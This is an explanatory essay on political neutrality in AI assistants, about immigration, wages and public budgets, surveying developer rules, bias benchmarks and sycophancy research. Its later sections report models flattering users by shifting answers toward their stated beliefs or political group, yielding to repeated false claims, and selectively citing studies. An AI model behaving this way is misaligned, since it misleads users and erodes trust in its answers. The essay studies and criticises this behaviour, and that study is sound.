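| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Federal principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user simply asks the question | Accurate and balanced information in neutral terms, with no opinion | An objective answer that is frank about uncertainty | A truthful answer that acknowledges contradictory evidence |
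| The user asks for the best case that they are a cost | Claude should usually make it | The model can take that side | The model may do so, because the user asked |
| The user asks which side the assistant is on | Claude should discuss perspectives without taking sides | The model can take a side when asked | The model may answer, because the user asked |
| A business has told the assistant to argue one side | Operators can turn off balance | Developers can request a viewpoint | Developers may build in a partisan judgment only if users can readily see it |

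The last row shows the most important difference. Suppose a company sells an agency a help desk chatbot with a hidden instruction to stress the costs of immigration. The federal principle forbids this unless the agency's staff can readily see the slant. It is a good rule, and developers could reasonably extend it to consumer products, because users can't allow for an instruction they don't know about.

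The rules agree much more closely on the first row. The better answer on budgets in the previous section would probably satisfy all three, but a much worse answer might also pass. An assistant could quote Cato's gain of $14.5 trillion, then the Center for Immigration Studies' cost of $68,000 per person, and add that experts disagree. This answer would be accurate, neutral in tone and representative of two perspectives. But the two figures cover different people and periods, so the user would learn very little from comparing them.

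### Who decides what is contested?

Under Anthropic's rules, an assistant should give several perspectives where consensus is lacking and be accurate everywhere. It therefore has to decide first whether consensus is lacking, which is difficult for the taxpayer question because there is more consensus on some parts of it than on others. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate that recent immigration would cut federal deficits by $0.9 trillion is uncertain, but it is a reasonable basis for a direct answer about the federal budget through 2034. Lifetime fiscal effects are much more disputed.

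A lack of "empirical or moral consensus" is not always the reason for the dispute. Estimates of immigration's effect on public budgets that include a share of defense spending differ from those that leave it out because they answer different questions. An assistant that presents them as two perspectives on one question follows the rule but confuses the user. It should instead explain what each figure measures.

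Anthropic's passage on political topics also doesn't explain how much weight each perspective should get. Stray (2025), of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a way to settle this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. He thinks objectivity is too incoherent a concept to be useful, and would let the public judge instead. Under his standard of "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

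Suppose 70% of people who want less immigration and 70% of people who want more approve of one answer about budgets. A second answer gets 90% approval from the first group and 60% from the second. If the groups are the same size, the second answer has the higher average approval, at 75% compared with 70%, but the first does better on Stray's test because both groups approve of it equally.

A developer could run this test in practice, and it requires only that people feel fairly represented, not that they agree. But people can approve of an answer that contains a wrong figure, and most won't know whether a 30-year estimate should include immigrants' grandchildren. The test therefore works better for checking tone and omissions than for weighing evidence. Someone also has to decide which topics are controversial enough to need it.

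For federal agencies, whoever handles complaints may make the decision. An official who dislikes an accurate answer about immigration could report it as biased, and the seller might find it easier to make the model vaguer than to defend the answer. The truth-seeking principle gives the seller grounds to refuse, but a company might not risk a contract over one sentence about deficits.

### Should an assistant keep its conclusions to itself?

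*Professional reticence* means keeping one's own opinions out of one's work, as a tax accountant usually does with clients. Claude's constitution refers to "norms of professional reticence", as quoted in a review by the blogger Szczesny, and Anthropic compares Claude with most professionals who deal with the public. The sociologist Max Weber similarly argued in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation* that professors should keep party politics out of the lecture room, partly because their students had to listen and could not answer back.

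Users can answer back, but a chatbot's developer has another reason to want it to be reticent, because the same model answers many people. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, since its way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice. If a model favors less immigration because of an accident in its training data, everyone who asks about the subject will get the same slant.

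The case against reticence is that withholding a well-supported conclusion also misinforms people. The press critic Jay Rosen calls the habit of reporting as if one had no position "the view from nowhere", and argues that it gives journalists an authority they haven't earned. The philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should present a question as open only if reason and evidence leave more than one answer reasonable, not merely because people disagree. By Hand's standard, an assistant shouldn't treat a factual question as open just because Republicans and Democrats answer it differently.

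Hand's standard seems right for facts and Weber's for policy. The two conflict less than they appear to, because Weber also thought a good teacher's first task was to make students face facts inconvenient for their own party. An assistant can state that recent immigration has probably helped the federal budget and cost states and cities money, then decline to say whether the country should admit fewer people.

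Judgments about the quality of evidence are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether Cato's $14.5 trillion estimate is believable. A good assistant would answer that the figure is at the high end, because it assigns immigrants none of the cost of defense or old debt and leaves out the cost of schooling their US-born children. That answer is better than reporting only that supporters find the estimate careful and critics find it inflated. Some of Cato's supporters would dislike the conclusion, but it implies nothing about how many immigrants to admit. The assistant could be wrong, and its mistake would reach a great many users. But it could make equally widespread mistakes in choosing which supporters and critics to quote, and giving its reasons lets users check them.

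In a week of conversations that Anthropic analyzed for its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. This suggests that Claude would disappoint very few people by declining to recommend a candidate, and that a habit of withholding factual conclusions could do more harm because it could affect many more.

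## Do today's assistants lean to one side on such questions?

Most tests find that AI models lean left on political questions. But nearly all of these tests measure opinions, tone or balance, and few check whether the answers are accurate. A model that favors generous immigration policies could still report the wage studies correctly, and one that is neutral about policy could get them wrong.

### Predicting what economists found

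*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are better at predicting the results of economic studies when those results suit supporters of government intervention or when they suit supporters of free markets. The researchers began with 10,490 findings that Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) had collected from 2,595 papers in five leading economics journals and three leading finance journals for an earlier benchmark, *EconCausal*. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect.

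Four models (versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) then read each finding without its result. They stated which direction a supporter of government intervention would expect the result to take, and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The two directions differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The minimum wage is a typical case, because supporters of free markets would expect an increase to reduce employment, while supporters of intervention would expect it not to.

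Twenty models predicted whether each effect was positive, negative, not statistically significant or mixed. Closed models, which the public can't download, got 60.8% of the contested findings right and 74.5% of the others. Open models got 51.7% of the contested findings right and 63.8% of the others.

For 878 of the contested findings, the published result matched one side's expectation. The models' accuracy depended on which side that was:

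| Model | Accuracy when the result was pro-government | Accuracy when the result was pro-market | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
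| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the pro-government results, and the exceptions are in the last three rows of the table. The average gaps barely changed when Lee and colleagues reworded the prompt in several ways.

### Is the gap a bias?

The models look more lopsided when their mistakes are given as percentages than when they are counted. Of the 878 results, 507 were pro-government and 371 were pro-market. The average closed model got about 139 of the pro-government results wrong (about 27%) and about 133 of the pro-market ones (about 36%).

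A model would probably show this pattern if, when unsure, it guessed the answer that published research more often supports. About 58% of the published results were pro-government, as were about 60% of the models' predictions that matched either side. Guessing this way is reasonable if the published results fairly represent the truth, but they may not, because journals and researchers choose which questions and results to publish, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

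They also checked whether the pro-market results were simply harder to predict. After they matched 352 results from each side by topic and difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. Difficulty therefore probably isn't the main reason for the gap, although the difficulty ratings came from another model. The check can't rule out that the models were guessing from the published record, because they would have made the same guesses on the matched results.

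The direction of the mistakes is a better measure of a lean. The closed models' errors favored the pro-government side more often than the pro-market side, but the difference was only about 2% of all errors. For the open models, it was about 7%. There is some evidence that post-training can widen the gap, which grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points in Qwen 3-8B and from 11.5 to 16.4 in Qwen 3-14B. But both models are from one family, and several of the newest models in the study had almost no gap.

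Whatever causes the gap, a user who asks GPT-5.2 about a contested policy is more likely to get a wrong prediction when the published result is pro-market.

The labels are another possible source of error. Two economics professors accepted 94% and 98% of a sample of the ideological labels, but they saw the models' answers before judging them, which makes it easier to agree. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to extract the published results from the papers, and economists approved about 87% of the checked entries that made it into the benchmark. Random labeling errors would lower accuracy on both sides, so they probably didn't create the gap.

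A more basic problem is that the answer counted as correct for each question is one paper's result. If the benchmark included questions on the Miami dispute, a model that predicted a large wage loss for high school dropouts would be scored right on a question drawn from Borjas's paper and wrong on one drawn from Peri and Yasenov's.

The benchmark is also weak evidence of how models lean on immigration, because the issue doesn't neatly divide supporters of government from supporters of markets. The Cato Institute wants free markets and more immigration, while some supporters of a large welfare state worry about newcomers' effect on wages. A model with a pro-government lean could therefore err in either direction on immigration. The gap varied a lot by subject, from about 20 points in health care to 1 point in trade. It was moderate in labor economics, but Lee and colleagues don't report a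 separate figure for immigration.

### When the answer is "no clear effect"

The models showed another weakness in the original benchmark that may matter more when the literature is mixed. Across its tasks, the 19 models got 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative effects right, but only 35% of mixed effects and 19% of cases where the paper found no statistically significant effect.

Studies of immigration and wages often end in one of those last two ways. The British study, for example, had a mixed result, with a gain for the average native and a loss near the bottom of the pay scale. A model that tends to describe every cause as having a clear effect could misreport this as only a gain or only a loss, and the error could favor either party.

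Models also relied too much on results from other settings. Lee and colleagues showed them one study's result and asked them to predict the result of a related study in another setting. When the two results differed, average accuracy was only 44%, about 12 points lower than when the models saw no example. An assistant that had just read about wage gains for low-educated natives in Denmark might therefore expect the same in the United States, where Altonji and Card found a loss. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 81% of the time when the results differed, so newer models may avoid much of the problem.

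Low scores on these questions don't necessarily mean that a model is weak in economics. Three economists who tried a small sample of them did worse than the closed models at predicting a study's result from its setting. Guessing what a study found without reading it is hard, and an assistant with web search can often read the study.

### Even treatment of opposing requests

Developers mostly test whether a model treats the two political sides alike, not whether its answers to empirical questions lean to one side. Anthropic does this with *paired prompts*, two requests on one topic from opposing political sides. For example, a model might have to write a persuasive essay for stricter immigration laws and another for looser ones. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models by comparing the depth, engagement and strength of evidence of the answers in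 each pair.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four similar. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-5, which ran without a system prompt, while the Claude models had one that told them to be even-handed. But Gemini also ran without a system prompt, and it came first.

When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, which eases the worry about one company's model grading its rivals. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude rightly failed such pairs, since writing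 an essay for one side and only a comment like that for the other is not equal treatment. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so its 66% score depends partly on the choice of grader.

More recent Claude models score even higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Much of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

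None of this shows that the facts in the answers are right. Suppose a model writes one essay arguing that immigrants drain public budgets and another arguing the opposite. The first cites only the National Academies' highest estimate of the annual cost, and the second only Cato's estimate of a $14.5 trillion gain, both without caveats. If the essays are equally detailed and persuasive, the pair can get full marks even though both would mislead a reader.

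A grader that expects equally strong evidence in answers to opposite requests might also mark an accurate model as biased. For example, the deficit fell under President Clinton, so an honest answer to a request for evidence that it rose has to be weaker than an answer to a request for evidence that it fell.

An assistant can become more even-handed without becoming more accurate. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, but on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

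### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. On the border, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The model GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalized answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, gave the assistant's own political opinion, covered one side selectively or refused without good reason.

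The worst bias scores for the older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All of the models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This suggests that a test with only neutral questions would miss some of the bias.

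OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers are political. If one in 20 were, fewer than one in 500 political answers would be biased. If only one in 1,000 were, up to one in ten could be.

OpenAI's five categories come closer to measuring factual quality than Anthropic's main score does, because one of them, selective coverage, includes leaving out one side's evidence. But an answer that gives both sides and misstates a 0.3% wage effect as 3% could still score well. OpenAI's test also excludes web search, so it doesn't measure whether an assistant picks one-sided sources.

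### What users see as slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judge their slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

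Democrats saw the slant too, so it is hard to dismiss this as partisan complaining. But perceived slant doesn't show that the answers were wrong. Most of the questions were about values, such as whether a policy's benefits outweighed its harms, so they often had no correct answer. Even on a factual question, people can only report how an answer strikes them. A Republican may see slant in a true statement that the deficit fell under Clinton, and a false claim that immigration cuts every worker's pay by 5% but is worth it for the economy might seem balanced.

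The Washington Post ran a similar test on newer models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). It asked the chatbots the study's questions, limited answers to 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

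OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. Thirty words is very little space, but Gemini usually presented both sides. More balance isn't always better, since Gemini did this even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

OpenAI's models can do quite well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's because the tests measure different behavior. Anthropic's uses paired prompts that tell a model to argue each side in turn, whereas the Post asked open questions and let the model choose a side. A model may write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same side whenever nobody tells it which to take.

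What counts as a lean also depends on the country and the task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The texts didn't favor any party, and most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, which was very different from its result in the Post's test. Grok was the exception, and it differed most from the other models on migration, among other issues. The study's findings are about the positions in the texts, so they don't show whether Grok's facts about migration were better or worse.

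Tests with a fresh account can miss differences between users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked the same questions in their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by a very small amount, 0.10 standard deviations, and the shift came from what they emphasized rather than from open recommendations. Such a shift could still matter for immigration, where emphasis alone can slant an accurate answer.

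### Political quizzes

Many studies of political bias have given models a quiz such as the Political Compass, which asks whether people agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. The quiz measures attitudes toward things like redistribution and authority, so a model could agree with every statement in favor of redistribution and still describe the research on immigration and wages correctly.

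The scores aren't very stable either. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the quiz to five models in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs, the model that scored further left (or more libertarian) in English did not in Spanish or French, though some of these pairs had very similar scores to begin with. Fresh translations and different wording left the general pattern in place but changed the size of some shifts, and occasionally their direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study with other questions in five European languages that found very few significant differences, so the problem depends on the quiz.

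Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. If an assistant refuses to say whether taxes are too high, we can't infer whether it would give the right figure for the taxes that immigrants pay.

### Accuracy on immigration

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right. Election news changes daily, however, so an assistant that gets a candidate's latest position wrong may still describe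 a 2003 wage study correctly.

None of these tests compares assistants' answers about immigrants' effect on wages or public budgets with the research. The economic benchmark comes closest, but it tests only whether a model can predict the direction of an effect. A model could correctly predict "negative" and still tell the user that wages fell by 30% when the study found 0.3%, or apply a result for dropouts to all workers. For budgets, it would be more important to test whether an answer specifies which level of government it means and whether it counts immigrants' children, but none of these evaluations checks either.

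So a left-leaning assistant may well leave out the possible wage loss to dropouts or the cost to states and cities, but this is a guess. The measured lean on policy questions is a good reason to check for such omissions. It doesn't justify assuming that an assistant's wage figure is too optimistic and lowering it, because these studies haven't measured that kind of error.

They also don't test whether an assistant gives the same wage estimate in Spanish as in English. The correct estimate for American workers doesn't depend on the language, so if the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong.

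## How should an assistant answer a user who is already sure?

Some users state an answer instead of asking for one. One might write, "Immigrants obviously cut wages, and studies that deny it are bought." Another might write, "Every serious economist knows immigration raises everyone's wages." Both are partly right, and an assistant should give both the same account of the evidence.

| Part of the claim | "Immigrants obviously cut wages, and studies that deny it are bought" | "Every serious economist knows immigration raises everyone's wages" |
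|---|---|---|
| Supported | Some workers probably earn less, such as the lowest-paid in the British data | Some workers earn more, and the average native in the British data gained |
| Overstated | "Obviously cut wages": the average effect is small, and economists still dispute the loss for high-school dropouts | "Raises": most estimates of the average effect are close to zero |
| Unsupported | "Bought" | "Every serious economist" and "everyone's" |

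The dispute over bias among immigration researchers was about their political beliefs, not about money. Leading journals have published estimates that immigration lowers wages more often than other outlets, which would be unlikely if someone were paying to hide those findings.

An assistant can begin its reply to either user with the same sentences:

> On average, immigration changes native-born workers' pay very little. Pooled studies suggest that pay falls by about 0.3% for each percentage point that immigrants add to the workforce, but they combine different kinds of estimate, and pay rose in some places. Economists disagree mainly about workers who didn't finish high school, with some finding clear losses and others almost none. Workers whose skills complement the newcomers' can earn more.

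To the first user it could add:

> You're right that some workers can lose, but the loss is neither obvious nor general. I know of no evidence that researchers who find small effects were paid to find them. Economists disagree mostly about who to count as low-skilled and which survey to use.

And to the second:

> So you're right that some workers gain, but others can lose, and economists don't all agree. In a 2013 poll of leading American economists, half thought that more low-skilled immigration would leave many low-skilled Americans substantially worse off unless somebody compensated them.

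The endings differ because the users made different mistakes, but both replies give the same figures in the same order. A mirrored pair like this one tests whether a model gives both users the same account of the evidence, whereas developers' paired prompts mostly test whether it argues equally well for each side.

### When a user's word counts as evidence

An assistant shouldn't ignore what users tell it, because they sometimes know things that it doesn't. Goldman's calculation for one expert agreeing with another works for a user's assertion too. It is a form of *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability:

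odds after = odds before × Pr(the user says it, given that it is true) / Pr(the user says it, given that it is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If people would make the claim about as often whether or not it were true, hearing a user make it should hardly change the odds an assistant assigns to it.

Suppose an assistant puts the chance that recent immigration has cut roofers' pay in a particular town at 30%. A user who lives there insists that it has. Of the people who might write this, 60% would do so if it were true and 50% would do so if it weren't, perhaps because of their politics or a bad year. The ratio of 60% to 50% is 1.2. Multiplying the original odds of 0.43 by 1.2 gives 0.51, which raises the probability from 30% to 34%.

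The user then says it four more times. Someone who has said it once would probably repeat it whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at about 34%. An assistant that treated the five messages as independent would multiply the odds by 1.2 five times and arrive at 52%. Adding "I'm absolutely certain" should raise the probability only if people who are certain are right more often than people who are hesitant, and the two users above are equally certain of opposite things.

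Suppose the user supplies payroll records showing that roofers' starting pay fell after new crews arrived, while it rose in similar towns nearby. If such records are four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that it is true rises to 67%. The assistant should change its answer about roofers in that town, but its estimate of the national average should hardly change.

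A new study can also justify a large change, depending on what it measured and how well. The fact that a user has found a study showing losses is weak evidence by itself, because about 60% of the estimates in the largest meta-analysis are negative and a determined user could find such a study whatever the truth was. If the user cites the Miami paper by Borjas, the assistant has presumably already taken it into account and shouldn't change its answer.

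An assistant can't calculate how to respond to a user, because nobody knows the real probabilities in a conversation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use Bayes' rule to judge whether a model should have changed its answer, not to describe how models work. They leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should get, which they think depends on the assistant's role and the stakes.

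### Models that give way

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to move its answer toward what the user seems to believe. Ethan Perez and colleagues were the first to measure it on a large scale, in 2022. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses their test to study sycophancy at different stages of training, and says the test counts how often a model agrees with opinions the user has expressed on politics, philosophy and language processing.

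Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later offered an explanation. The people and models that rate answers in post-training give higher ratings to those that agree with the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give way partly because they treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. They told four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases. The models also followed false claims from other sources, and an apparently credible source, such as an expert, influenced them much more than the user did.

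*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) quotes a 2024 result in which just asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Newer tests apply pressure for longer. In one study, described in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026), seven models were given the same false statement repeatedly within a conversation. The most resistant model endorsed it in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

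The better models did well on these figures, but one of the claims was that a square has five sides. Models can probably resist that claim more easily than "immigration cuts wages", for which they can always find a supporting study.

Changing an answer under pressure can also improve it. SycEval, a 2025 test, separates corrections from changes that replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, the two kinds of change rose and fell together. When models had enough room, pushback led them to correct mistakes more than it led them to abandon right answers. A test that allows only short replies may therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is in ordinary use.

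Test results also depend on how the user's pushback is scripted. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that SycEval changes the timing and strength of the pushback at once, and that other tests fix the number of turns and what the user says. *FIGS* (2026) uses a simulated user who adapts over ten turns, in 500 scenarios. In one, the user is anxious about a performance review and presses the model to justify manipulating test data. FIGS gives separate scores for whether the model keeps or changes its position when it should and whether it acknowledges what the user has told it. An assistant should show some sympathy to a roofer who has lost work without changing the estimate it gives.

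According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), earlier research found that sycophancy grows as users move from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding that a user's opinion can override a model's stored knowledge regardless of the expertise the user claims, and that saying "I believe" has more effect than reporting someone else's belief. These last two patterns don't fit Bayes' rule well, because real expertise should affect the answer to some degree and the choice of pronoun should hardly matter.

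*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a sycophantic assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose the first user asks for evidence and the assistant picks studies that fit what the user has said. The user becomes surer that immigration cuts wages because they treat each study as independent evidence, although the assistant chose the studies to match their belief. The user's only mistake is to assume that the studies are a fair sample. With over a thousand estimates on each side, an assistant could keep doing this for either user without making a false statement.

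### Political identity

Sometimes a user reveals a political identity without giving an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested identity and opinion separately. They wrote 450 short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy question and asked 13 models to comment on them. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

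All 13 models shifted toward the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward opinions the user stated, but the models most affected by the user's group tended to be least affected by stated opinions, and vice versa. The table shows the distance between each model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

| Model | Group only | Opinion only |
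|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means that Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. A test that used only opinions would have rated it as resistant to sycophancy, even though its stance shifted greatly when it was given the user's group. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right, toward the group label rather than the stated opinion.

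The models were asked for an opinion, so a change of stance doesn't mean they got facts wrong. But their replies omitted one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when they knew nothing about the user, 20% when they knew the user's group, 28% when they knew the user's opinion and 39% when they knew both. Many of the 13 models are small or old, immigration wasn't one of the five policy areas, and the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). I would be surprised if the best current assistants shifted by 15 points, but a user wouldn't notice omissions like these.

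Assistants that remember past conversations can infer a user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred.

Some personal details should change an answer. If a user works as a roofer, the assistant should look for evidence on roofers or other low-paid workers, because that is probably what the user wants to know. Whether the user is conservative or progressive doesn't change which workers the question is about, so it shouldn't change which figures the assistant reports or leaves out.

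### Contradicting users by reflex

A developer could reduce sycophancy by making a model distrust what users say. The model would then tell a user who is sure immigration lowers wages that it doesn't, and tell a user who is sure it doesn't that it does. Its answers would still depend on the user's belief, only in the opposite direction. Most tests of sycophancy would miss this because they measure how far a model shifts toward the user's view and treat zero as the best score.

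Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopt a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The suggestion came from either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. In half the cases the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

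By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But it was almost as unlikely to accept a claim from a textbook as from a stranger, whereas Sonnet 5 accepted claims from nearly everyone. An ideal assistant would often accept claims from a textbook and rarely from a stranger. Instructing models to resist the user's opinions didn't achieve this, because it also made them less likely to accept claims from good sources. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 internal weights that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

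*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) examined 1,000 cases in which a model was wrong and the user tentatively suggested the right answer. After training with the paper's method, which aims to avoid both errors, three older models accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections. Rejecting the rest wasn't necessarily unreasonable, because a hesitant guess is weak evidence even when it is right. A fairer test is how much the model should have changed its estimate given the information it had, which is the approach *BASIL* (2025) takes. It found that social pressure sometimes accidentally brought a model that changed its estimate too little closer to the correct probability.

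On wages, an assistant that avoids both errors would ignore the first user's fifth repetition but read the new study that the user links to. If the study changed its mind, it would say why, for example "that study follows individual workers, which most earlier ones didn't". If it can't name anything new, it probably shouldn't have changed its answer.

### What corrections do to people

In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration* (2020), the economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth asked a representative sample of Americans how immigration affects the labor market, then showed some of them research that found no adverse effects. Those who saw the research revised their beliefs and became more supportive of immigration, both in their answers and in the petitions they signed. The effects persisted in a later survey that hid its connection to the first.

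The participants read Card's study of the Mariel boatlift. Haaland and Roth (2017) call the study's results the "actual labor market consequences" in their preregistered plan for *Beliefs about the Labor Market Impact of Immigration*, but economists still dispute those results. So the experiment shows that people will change their views on immigration after reading one side of a mixed literature. Reading only Borjas's estimates might well have moved them the other way, though the experiment didn't test this.

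Other corrections have had much less effect. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, on the size of the immigrant population. Americans greatly overestimate it. In one study, they thought 28% of the population was foreign-born when the true figure was 12% (Sides, Good Authority). Telling people the right number didn't consistently change their attitudes.

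One plausible reason for the difference is that a fear of lower wages is an argument against immigration, while a population share alone is not. Someone who dislikes immigration at 28% may dislike it at 12% too. But this can't be the full explanation. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, which is also a common argument against immigration, and again found only a muted effect. They point to motivated reasoning and to people turning to another argument when they lose one.

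An assistant should judge a correction by whether the user now has a more accurate view of the evidence. A correction can succeed even if the user's views on policy barely change, because those views also depend on values.

Conversations with an AI can shift even firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it using evidence chosen for that person. Their belief in it fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

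In 2026 the journal Science attached a warning, called an expression of concern, to the paper after the researchers reported mistakes in their data and in how they had screened participants. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the results with his students in two separate experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%.

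A conversation also seems to work better than a fact sheet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested this on conspiracy theories about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. Talking to an AI lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of information.

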